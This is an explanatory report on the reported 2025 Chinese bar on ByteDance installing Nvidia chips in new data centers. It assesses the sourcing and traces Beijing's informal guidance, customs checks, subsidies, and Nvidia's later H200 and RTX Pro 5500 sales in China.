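# The reported 2025 Chinese bar on ByteDance using Nvidia chips in new data centers

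## What was reported about ByteDance, and how strong is the evidence?

On 26 November 2025 The Information, an American technology news outlet, reported that Chinese regulators had blocked ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers. ByteDance is the Beijing company that owns TikTok. Nvidia is the American designer of the processors that most Chinese developers prefer for training large AI models. The article, by Qianer Liu, was headlined *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. For three years, American rules had limited what Nvidia could sell to Chinese companies. By this account, the Chinese government was now stopping ByteDance from installing chips it had already bought.

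The direct evidence for the bar is thin. It comes from one reporter citing two unnamed employees, and no one has pointed to a published order. But separate reporting on Chinese policy in the same months makes the bar believable.

### The chips and the American limits on them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers keep large fleets of accelerators for research, for training (building models from data) and for inference (running finished models for users in their products), according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

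ByteDance does both at very large scale. It has more than a billion users, its Doubao models are among the stronger ones worldwide, and its cloud unit, Volcano Engine, sells computing power to other companies. It was spending 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, which relayed a Financial Times report. By May 2026 it was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for that year, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026).

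Since 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced products to Chinese companies. Fortune (2025) described a cycle in which Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could legally sell in China and Washington then tightened the rules. In October 2023, for example, the Biden administration closed what it saw as a loophole and ended Chinese sales of two important chips (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*).

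The H20 came out of the same cycle. It is slower than Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, but until April 2025 it was the most powerful AI processor Nvidia could legally sell in China, according to Chen's South China Morning Post article, *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. That month the Trump administration restricted the H20 too, and Lim (2025) reported the cost to Nvidia in the Fortune article *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*. But by late November, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard listed the H20 among the scaled-down chips that Washington allowed.

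### Who said what

The claims in The Information's article do not all come from the same people. Three people with direct knowledge of ByteDance's purchases said that it had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company. The Information added that ByteDance hoarded the chips because it was racing to secure computing power and feared that Washington might suddenly cut off supply.

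Two ByteDance employees reported the bar and said it was imposed in "recent months". Employees are well placed to know that a data center plan has changed and that the company blames regulators for the change. They may know much less about which office gave the instruction, how widely it applied, or how long officials meant it to last.

The Information wrote that the bar "means" ByteDance "is sitting on chips it can't use". This wording presents the idle chips as a consequence of the bar, and it is unclear whether the employees described unused hardware or the reporter inferred it. The inference is reasonable because ByteDance was hoarding chips and building new sites for them. It would be weaker if older data centers had spare space and power, or if ByteDance could replace ageing chips there with new ones.

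Other reporting supports the account of hoarding. Nikkei Asia reported, in an article carried by KrASIA, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, had begun preparing in 2024 for a possible American curb on the H20. Together they asked Nvidia for around one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. Nvidia delivered fewer because the April restriction came first. Chen cited another report from The Information that Chinese firms, including these three, ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025.

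ByteDance's share of this is harder to establish. The South China Morning Post reported on 31 December 2025 that the company had spent roughly 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips that year, and planned to spend about 100 billion yuan in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip, in China. Reuters relayed the story but said it could not immediately verify it. Alibaba, one of ByteDance's rivals, owns the newspaper.

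The Financial Times, as relayed by EqualOcean, also gave a figure of 85 billion yuan, but as ByteDance's budget for AI processors of all makes in 2026 rather than 2025. This fits the account's other figures, which put the planned total for 2026 at 160 billion yuan, with about half for advanced semiconductors. Both newspapers may be right, because the Financial Times described a plan made without certain access to Nvidia chips and the Post described one that assumed access. Someone may instead have moved the figure from one year to the other. Either way, 85 billion yuan is an unconfirmed estimate of the 2025 purchases, and it doesn't measure the idle stock because it would include chips already in use.

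Independent estimates also do not settle whether ByteDance was the largest buyer. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, counts Chinese customers as a single group. The claim that ByteDance ranked first therefore depends on The Information's three sources, though nothing in the spending reports makes it unlikely.

### Relays and replies

Reuters relayed the story within hours, first in a one-line alert, *Chinese Regulators Blocked ByteDance From Using Nvidia Chips In New Data Centers* (2025), and then in the longer article that The Standard printed. Both attributed the bar to The Information and cited no Reuters source for it, so the many headlines that followed repeated a single report. Reuters did have its own reporting on guidance requiring state-funded data centers to use Chinese AI chips, and it mentioned that guidance alongside the ByteDance bar. It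 did not report that the bar resulted from the guidance, and it is unknown whether ByteDance's new sites had received any state money.

The "regulatory landscape", an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters in November, "does not allow us to offer a competitive data center GPU in China", which left the market to fast-growing foreign competitors. This does not confirm the reported bar, because it mentions neither ByteDance nor any Chinese order. It also closely resembles Nvidia's warning to investors in August, quoted by Fortune (2025), that it might be unable to make a competitive data center product for China that the US government would approve. The obstacle in August was plainly Washington, but the November wording could refer to either government or to both. *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes a September 2026 statement in which Nvidia's spokesperson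 blamed both American export controls and "China's own limits on US imports", but that statement concerned imports in general.

ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Reuters' article carried no comment from Beijing. The company's silence is weak evidence of whether the report is true, because companies have many reasons not to discuss instructions from a regulator, although ByteDance does sometimes deny reports about its chips. In April 2025, for example, the Chinese business outlet Caijing reported that ByteDance had built up a stockpile worth about 100 billion yuan and sold part of it to Tencent and Alibaba, and ByteDance called the information "untrue", as Chen recorded.

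### What the bar covered

The reported bar concerned only one step out of four, installing Nvidia chips in new data centers. Chips that a company cannot install can still be legal to buy, and much of the confusion in later retellings comes from treating the bar as a ban on Nvidia.

| Step | Part of the reported bar on ByteDance? | Related reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chip | No | In August 2025 regulators asked firms to halt new orders, according to Bloomberg as cited in The Standard |
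| Importing it into China | No | From April 2025 Nvidia needed US approval to export the H20, according to Chen |
| Installing it in a new data center | Yes | Separate guidance covered state-funded projects, according to Reuters in The Standard |
| Running it in an existing data center | No | No known report of an order to ByteDance to switch chips off |

Regulators had previously given ByteDance instructions about buying chips. Liu reported earlier, in *Chinese Regulators Tell Local Tech Firms to Buy Fewer Nvidia Chips*, that officials had told ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to cut back on foreign AI chips. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, went further and told companies including ByteDance to end their tests and orders of one Nvidia model, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg's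 *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

That September order is probably why some secondary accounts attribute the data center bar to the CAC. Neither The Information's original report nor the news agencies' versions of it identified a regulator or cited a written order. Chinese regulators often deliver guidance privately, so the lack of a document is not a strong reason to disbelieve the employees. But without one, outsiders can't check whether officials forbade Nvidia chips outright, withheld approval from projects that included them, or gave advice that ByteDance thought it unwise to ignore.

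The number of idle chips, the chip models involved, and the length of the bar also went unreported. H20s are the obvious guess, given what Nvidia could legally sell in China and what ByteDance had been ordering.

MT Newswires' *Nvidia Chips Bought by ByteDance More Than Any Other Chinese Company* (2025), a short report published the same day, relayed a remark from The Information's article that China does not ban Nvidia's more powerful chips for training. If that describes an exemption, the bar was narrower than the headlines suggested and would have fallen mainly on weaker chips and on inference, where Chinese processors were already a workable substitute. The remark may also mean only that China had no general prohibition, and a single secondhand sentence is not enough to tell which reading is right. Even an exemption would have made little difference inside China in November 2025, because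 American rules kept Nvidia's strongest chips out.

### What later reporting adds

By December 2026, no second news organization appears to have confirmed the bar from its own sources, and none appears to have contradicted it. Only indirect evidence has accumulated, and some of it fits poorly with a strict and lasting bar.

ByteDance's spending plans seem most clearly at odds with the reported bar. Within five weeks of The Information's article, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance was preparing to spend more on Nvidia chips in 2026 than in 2025. The Financial Times reported a smaller plan to buy 20,000 H200s for about $20,000 each, or about $400 million in total, if the sales won approval, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*. A company that expected never to install another Nvidia chip in a new Chinese data center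 would have little reason to plan either purchase. ByteDance may have expected the bar to loosen or to exempt training, or it may have had room at older sites. The plans do not refute the employees' account, since both purchases depended on permission that ByteDance did not yet have. Chinese officials discouraged H200 deliveries in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

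What happened to the idle chips is unknown. No report has traced them to ByteDance's older data centers or shown them leaving the country. ByteDance was also using Nvidia chips abroad, but those were different chips. The day after The Information's article, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, in a story The Irish Times carried as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Chinese companies typically leased that capacity from non-Chinese owners, who already had the chips in place. The same was true of a later deployment in Malaysia, which ByteDance used through a cloud provider without importing any hardware into China, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*.

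Overseas capacity could replace only part of what a blocked data center in China would have done. Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country, so a model customized on a local client's data must be trained in China, according to industry insiders in the article The Irish Times published. The United States further limited the overseas option in November 2026 by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in third countries, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

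In September 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful Nvidia workstation card. ByteDance wanted about one million because Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could not meet demand, according to *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips*. The story originated with The Information, so it does not independently confirm that outlet's earlier reporting. It does make it doubtful that ByteDance was still choosing to leave a large stock of usable Nvidia chips idle by then, since a company that short of computing power would have used them wherever regulators allowed.

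## How did Beijing steer data centers away from Nvidia in 2025?

Chinese officials had pressed the country's companies to do without Nvidia for four months before the bar that two ByteDance employees described. Regulators applied almost all of that pressure privately. The only step they announced was a summons to Nvidia, which required nothing of Chinese buyers.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | Whom it concerned | What they did | Announced? |
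|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | CAC | Nvidia | Demanded an explanation of security risks in the H20 | Yes |
| July and August | CAC, with the NDRC and MIIT | Chinese technology companies | Questioned and discouraged H20 purchases | No |
| Mid-September | CAC | ByteDance, Alibaba and others | Told them to end tests and orders of the RTX Pro 6000D | No |
| September and October | Customs | Chip importers | Began strict checks at major ports | No |
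| October and early November | Unidentified regulators | New data centers with state money | Required Chinese AI chips | No |

The NDRC is the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and the MIIT is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

### From questions to cancelled orders

By September 2024, Chinese officials were urging companies to choose domestic chips over Nvidia's H20, and they introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 does not meet, according to a Bloomberg article of 12 August 2025 republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The issue became pressing in July 2025, when the Trump administration lifted its April restriction on the H20 and Chinese companies could order the chip again.

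On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia over the risk of "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to enter or control a device. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the CAC noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. It also cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. The CAC invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explained. Chinese companies could still legally buy the H20.

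The CAC and other agencies also called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and smaller companies and asked why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy from domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*.

Accounts differ on how far officials went in August. More than half a dozen people told Bloomberg that notices discouraged use of the H20, especially for government and national security work, but did not ban it outright. Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025) reported that the CAC told over a dozen companies at a meeting to halt H20 purchases. According to Notebookcheck, the Financial Times' sources also said that ByteDance and Alibaba were told to halt new orders.

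The discrepancy has carried over into later coverage. Reuters' *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports* credits Bloomberg with reporting an August request to halt new Nvidia orders, which is stronger than what Bloomberg published on 12 August. Officials may have written cautiously to many companies and spoken more bluntly to the largest. If they ordered a halt, it didn't hold for long, since Alibaba and ByteDance were still seeking H20s in early September, according to Benzinga's *Chinese Regulators Question Nvidia Orders But Alibaba And ByteDance Keep Buying* (2025).

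Then, in mid-September, the CAC ordered companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that buyers can repurpose for AI. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) cites its own sources, who asked for anonymity because the decision was not public. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, but Reuters described demand as tepid, so the order may have hurt the companies less than a ban on the H20 would have.

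It is uncertain whether the September order covered other Nvidia chips. The Financial Times first described an order to stop buying "all" Nvidia AI chips, then deleted the word "all", as a Bloomberg correction shows. In October, however, the newspaper's article *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* reported that the CAC had told companies to end orders and tests of "all Nvidia products". Bloomberg's independent reporting supports only the narrower version.

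Customs officers then began checking semiconductor shipments at major ports, in coordination with the CAC, three people told the Financial Times. Previously, officers had done little to stop chip imports as long as importers paid the duties. They first looked for the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, both of which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. One of the people said the officers later widened the search to all advanced chips, including those smuggled in violation of American rules. Some officers also examined whether companies had made false declarations about past imports, so a company could face trouble over chips it already owned.

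### The November guidance

On 5 November, Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) cited two unnamed sources who described guidance allowing only Chinese AI chips in new data center projects that had received any state funds. The guidance covered AMD and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's, including the H200 and B200, which American rules kept out of China but gray-market dealers sold there widely.

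Owners of data center projects that were less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel plans to buy more. Regulators would decide case by case on projects further along.

Suppose a company is building a site for 10,000 AI chips, and a city government has paid 1% of the cost. The site is 20% complete, with 1,000 Nvidia chips installed and 9,000 on order. The company must remove the installed chips, cancel the order and use Chinese chips for the whole site, because the guidance covers any project with state money, however small the share.

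Suppose a second site, with the same plan and funding, is 60% complete, with 6,000 Nvidia chips installed and 4,000 on order. Officials might let the company finish as planned, make it buy Chinese chips instead of the 4,000 on order, or make it remove all the Nvidia chips. The second option would leave engineers running two sets of hardware with different software. Reuters' sources gave no criteria for these decisions, so the owner could not predict the outcome.

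The sources also did not explain how officials measured completion. A finished but empty hall might count as well over 30% complete by construction spending but far less by installed equipment. Builders usually install chips after the building and its power supply are ready, so for most projects below the threshold, the cancelled purchases probably mattered more than the removals.

One of the sources said some projects had stopped before breaking ground. The only one described in detail was a facility in a northwestern province, where a private technology company had received state funding and planned to use Nvidia chips. Reuters did not name the company or the province.

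No one has published an estimate of how much computing capacity the guidance covered. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found that AI data center projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. It also reported that most Chinese data centers had received some state help with construction. Those findings suggest that the guidance was broad, but the $100 billion includes finished sites, and the sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces.

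The guidance may not have reached every state-backed project. A year later, Reuters found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects built around Nvidia processors that Washington restricted, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents, and the buyers included ventures with local government backing, state-owned engineering groups and universities, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). The total includes plans, signed contracts and completed installations, so some of the projects may predate the guidance or have received an exemption.

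### How unpublished guidance works

Chinese technology companies depend on the regulators who give them informal advice. The CAC oversees the registration of generative AI services, the MIIT licenses telecommunications and cloud businesses, and the NDRC has a say over large investments. A company that ignores a regulator's advice on chips may need that regulator's approval for something else a month later, so the regulator doesn't have to threaten a fine or cite a law.

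In August, the CAC discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips through informal instructions known as "window guidance", while the MIIT passed on similar warnings privately and the NDRC added its own, according to *China leans on Nvidia chip buyers* (2025), Fudzilla's summary of Financial Times reporting. Some companies cut their orders after officials asked them to justify the purchases. The article also cites a data center owner who told the Financial Times that buying Nvidia chips was "not banned" but had become "politically incorrect".

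Private guidance also lets officials set different terms for different companies and change them without announcing a reversal. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued in Bloomberg's August article that Beijing was using this uncertainty deliberately. He thought officials wanted enough captive demand to absorb Huawei's output, while still letting companies buy H20s for the rest of their needs. A published ban would have made that balance harder to keep.

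Each source may know only what an official told one company, and later summaries can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the November guidance as in force with no revocation date. But the entry relies on Reuters and dates from the day of the Reuters story, so it does not independently confirm the guidance or show that the guidance lasted.

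Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also offered AI data centers a 50% discount on industrial electricity if they used Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Tom's Hardware. That would bring the price down to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Additional cash incentives could cover roughly a year of a data center's running costs.

Technology companies had told regulators that using domestic chips raised their costs, according to China Economic Review's *China offers tech giants cheap power*, and the discounts addressed that complaint. Nvidia's chips were more energy-efficient than their Chinese counterparts, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). At half price, a site can use twice as much electricity for the same bill. The subsidies seem inconsistent with the earlier efficiency standards,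 since chips that draw more power for the same work should struggle to meet a standard that the H20 fails. Perhaps the standards measured something else, or officials applied them selectively. Reports of both the power discounts and the chip guidance relied on unnamed sources rather than a published rule.

By June 2026 the NDRC was leading work on a broader plan, according to Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the draft called for a national network of data centers, mostly run by state telecommunications companies, with local suppliers providing at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. Trivium China objected in *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had already given the spending figure, 2 trillion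 yuan over five years, when they published guidelines in January 2025. That objection doesn't address the 80% target. On paper, the target is looser than the all-Chinese rule of November 2025, although a target for a whole network could coexist with a stricter rule for individual sites.

### Did the November guidance cover ByteDance?

The November guidance applied to data centers that received state money, and ByteDance is a private company. If its new data centers had received such money, the reported bar may simply have been the guidance applied to one large company. If they had not, regulators were controlling which chips a private company used in data centers it had paid for itself, and other private companies could expect the same treatment.

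Neither The Information nor Reuters established which was the case, and neither has any later report. The suspended northwestern project shows that private ownership did not exempt a company that had accepted state funds. Most Chinese data centers had received such funds, so ByteDance's could easily have received them too. Local governments were also helping ByteDance and other companies with electricity costs, though it is unclear whether a power discount counted as state money.

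On the other hand, the CAC had already instructed ByteDance directly about Nvidia chips in September, without reference to who had paid for a site. Reuters reported on 5 November that state-funded projects had received their orders in "recent weeks". Three weeks later, The Information reported that ByteDance had been barred in "recent months". If the bar began in September, it probably came from a separate instruction, but "recent months" is too vague to show when it began.

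### Why Beijing did it

The goal of self-sufficiency best explains how regulators acted. It explains why they excluded AMD and Intel along with Nvidia, and why subsidies rewarded the use of Chinese chips. It also fits the timing, because senior officials had concluded by October that domestic chips performed comparably to Nvidia's China-specific models, according to the Financial Times. But Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the H20 would make running advanced AI models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies, as Bloomberg reported in Advisor Perspectives. Huawei was also struggling to make enough advanced chips, which may be why officials discouraged purchases before they tried to stop them.

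The CAC said it was worried about hidden access. The concern had some basis, because American lawmakers had introduced a bill to require location verification in advanced chips, and Trump administration officials were exploring whether tracking could help them catch smugglers. China had also restricted American products on security grounds before, including Micron's memory chips in critical infrastructure. But the CAC's statement relied on claims by Americans rather than on any test of an H20, and the security concern doesn't explain the November guidance well. A backdoor would be just as dangerous in a data center that was 60% complete as in one that was 20% complete, yet only the less complete one automatically had to remove its chips. The concern better explains why the August notices were strictest about government work.

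Both the Chinese government and ByteDance also feared that Washington would cut off supplies. ByteDance responded by stockpiling Nvidia chips, whereas officials wanted buyers to stop depending on them. Washington did restrict the H20 in April 2025, and in November 2026 it limited Chinese access to overseas data centers. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) includes one analyst's estimate that these data centers supplied roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok, Yew and Ng that China could not depend on the goodwill of individual American executives. For the government, fear of a cutoff is more a reason to pursue self-sufficiency than a competing motive.

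Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hinted at bargaining when he remarked after the September order that the two governments "have larger agendas to work out" (Reuters, *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases*, 2025). *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges as Beijing tries to push homegrown* (Gordon, 2025) notes that the order came days after Beijing found that Nvidia had violated antitrust law, and pressure on a prominent American company could be useful in trade talks. But American officials had presented renewed H20 sales as part of a trade deal, and Beijing publicly indicated that the sales were not part of one. Beijing was also discouraging H20 purchases, so it had little to gain from demanding more of the chips. The November guidance emerged during a pause in trade hostilities, days after Trump and Xi Jinping had met, when a bargaining threat would have been less useful than before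 the meeting.

National pride may have affected the timing. On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, according to a Financial Times report cited by Notebookcheck. A person close to the regulators told the newspaper that the remarks gave them "one more reason" to push Chinese chips, which suggests that Lutnick hastened a policy the regulators already favored.

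## What happened to Nvidia's China sales, and did Beijing relent?

Nvidia's sales of data center chips to China fell almost to zero in 2025. They recovered to $2.4 billion in the quarter ended 25 October 2026, but about three weeks later Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments. Before the shipments stopped, Beijing had relented a little. It let several companies import around 10,000 H200s each, while hundreds of thousands more remained in Hong Kong. It also signaled that companies could buy a weaker workstation card, but Nvidia could barely supply it.

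### Nvidia's own figures

Nvidia's reported China revenue in mid-2025 was a poor guide to how many AI chips reached Chinese data centers. The total included gaming cards and other products. Nvidia also assigned revenue to countries by where it sent the invoice, and a company could receive an invoice in one country and use the equipment in another. In the quarter ended July 2025, Nvidia billed $2.8 billion to China, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, even though it shipped no H20s to Chinese customers, according to Fortune. Nvidia's filing for the next quarter instead gave revenue by where customers had their headquarters, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025). That measure doesn't show where customers used the chips either.

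Nvidia's calls with investors give better figures for the chips themselves. In the *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, put H20 sales at about $50 million for the quarter ended October 2025. A year later, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she reported $2.4 billion from Hopper-generation data center products, including the H200, that Nvidia sold to China under American licences.

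| Quarter ended | China figure | What it counts | Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $3.7 billion | Everything billed to China | About $30 billion |
| July 2025 | $2.8 billion | Everything billed to China | $46.7 billion |
| July 2025 | Zero | H20s shipped to Chinese customers | $46.7 billion |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | H20 sales | $57.0 billion |
| January 2026 | Zero (forecast) | Data center computing products for China | $68.1 billion |
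| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Licensed Hopper products sold to China | $115.8 billion |

Little seems to have changed in the first half of 2026. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, disclosed that H200 deliveries to China had begun but were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Sales then recovered, but the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

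Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The claim makes sense only for new sales of AI accelerators, since Chinese companies still owned many Nvidia chips and rented others abroad. "Zero" also rounds down the $50 million of late 2025, and it was out of date by October 2026. The 95% is Huang's own figure. He had reason to stress the loss because he spent months lobbying Washington to allow H200 sales.

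Nvidia's H20 shipments to Chinese customers fell to zero in the quarter ended July 2025, months before Washington let anyone in China order an H200. Tom's Hardware nonetheless attributes the collapse in Nvidia's China sales to Beijing's controls on the H200.

### Two governments had to approve each H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing export licence applications case by case. BIS said applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer had compliance procedures such as screening its own customers.

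Washington also charged 25%, which Tom's Hardware describes as a cut of every sale and the Reuters story in AsiaOne describes as a tariff. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 chips, which enter the United States, where the importer pays the 25% before they go on to China. On a $20,000 chip, that would be $5,000 if customs officers used the sale price. The Trump administration had earlier announced a 15% cut of H20 sales, but in August 2025 Kress told investors that the administration had not published a regulation to put this into effect, according to Fortune (2025).

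By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. But the NDRC also had to approve each purchase, and for months it approved almost none.

Beijing loosened its position in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, two people told the Financial Times. In November one person told Reuters that several major internet companies had each obtained about that many.

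| Stage | Number of H200s | Original report |
|---|---|---|
| US allowances | Up to 100,000 per company | Financial Times, August 2026 |
| Chinese approvals | Possibly under 200,000 in total | The Information, July 2026 |
| Deliveries to mainland China | About 10,000 each to several companies | Financial Times, August 2026; Reuters, November 2026 |
| Storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Reuters, November 2026 |

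These numbers come from unnamed people in different months, so comparisons between them are rough, but the gaps are very large. If all ten licensed companies had the maximum allowance, Washington was willing to let about a million chips go to China. If "several" means five companies, about 50,000 chips, or 5% of that total, reached the mainland.

The Financial Times report said that Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland, and that regulators directed buyers toward Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Hong Kong cannot supply the power to run the chips. Permission to keep H200s there was therefore of little use to a company short of computing power. It is unclear whether The Information's figure for approvals included chips that would stay in Hong Kong.

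The August delivery to ByteDance shows that regulators were letting some new Nvidia chips into the mainland. The company received about half of the 20,000 H200s that the Financial Times had earlier reported it planned to buy. No report establishes whether it installed them in a new or existing data center, so the bar that its employees described in November 2025 may have remained in force. The permission for training also fits The Information's original article, which said that China did not ban Nvidia's more powerful chips for that purpose.

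### How many chips does $2.4 billion represent?

ByteDance reportedly expected to pay about $20,000 for each H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 chips.

Street prices imply fewer chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Caixin converted Nvidia's $2.4 billion to about 16 billion yuan, which implies 6.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the server cost about $112,500 per chip, up from about $37,500 a year earlier. $2.4 billion would buy about 21,000 chips at the October 2026 price and about 64,000 at the earlier one.

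Both street prices are too high for this purpose because they include the rest of the server and a dealer markup, in a market with very little supply, that Nvidia does not receive. The estimate of 120,000 is probably closer, although the true number would be lower if Nvidia charged more than $20,000 or if the total included hardware other than chips.

Reported deliveries to the mainland come to perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 chips. Either companies received more than anyone has reported, or Nvidia counted some chips as sold to China while they were still in Hong Kong. Counting them would be normal, because a seller usually records revenue when the buyer takes control of the goods, even if the goods have not cleared customs at their final destination. Caixin noted that American licence rules for the H20 covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

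But the $2.4 billion cannot cover the whole Hong Kong stock. At $20,000 each, the 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, so Nvidia can have recorded at most a fifth of that as revenue that quarter. Most of the rest was probably unsold. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and many of these are probably the same chips that Reuters' sources described in November.

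### The opening to the RTX Pro 5500

Beijing made a broader concession on the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with American export rules. Two people cited by Liu in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* said that when the MIIT asked companies for their purchase plans in September 2026, it was signaling that it could allow some of them to buy the card. The signal was not a published approval, but the companies acted on it.

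By 20 October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, over $35 billion in total, according to a Reuters report summarized in The Next Web's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent order $35bn of Nvidia chips, Reuters reports* (2026). A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, because they hoped Washington would allow something more powerful, but that hope had since faded.

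The companies planned to use the new cards mainly for inference. In July, officials had wanted Chinese processors to get priority for that work, so allowing millions of Nvidia cards for it would be a considerable retreat.

But Nvidia could not make enough of them. One of Reuters' sources said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027, while orders from China alone had passed 6 million. Two sources expected Nvidia to give much of its production capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next platform for large data centers.

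Bloomberg's near-term estimate was even lower. In early November it reported that Chinese buyers would receive tens of thousands of cards over the next few months, roughly 1% of orders worth $70 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. The same report included one large buyer's projection that deliveries could reach 700,000 by the end of 2027, according to Walker (2026), in *Nvidia expected to deliver only 1% of 6 million chips*. That would be about 12% of the 6 million ordered, and the two estimates are compatible because they cover different periods.

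A few cards had probably reached Chinese companies by early December. ByteDance and others found in early tests that they could link many of the cards to pretrain small AI models, according to a report by The Information relayed in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026). Pretraining is the stage of building a model that needs the most computing power. The companies may have run these tests on early samples, which Nvidia had told customers to expect in December, or on cards outside China. Nvidia had scheduled commercial deliveries to begin in the first quarter of 2027, and no known report describes one.

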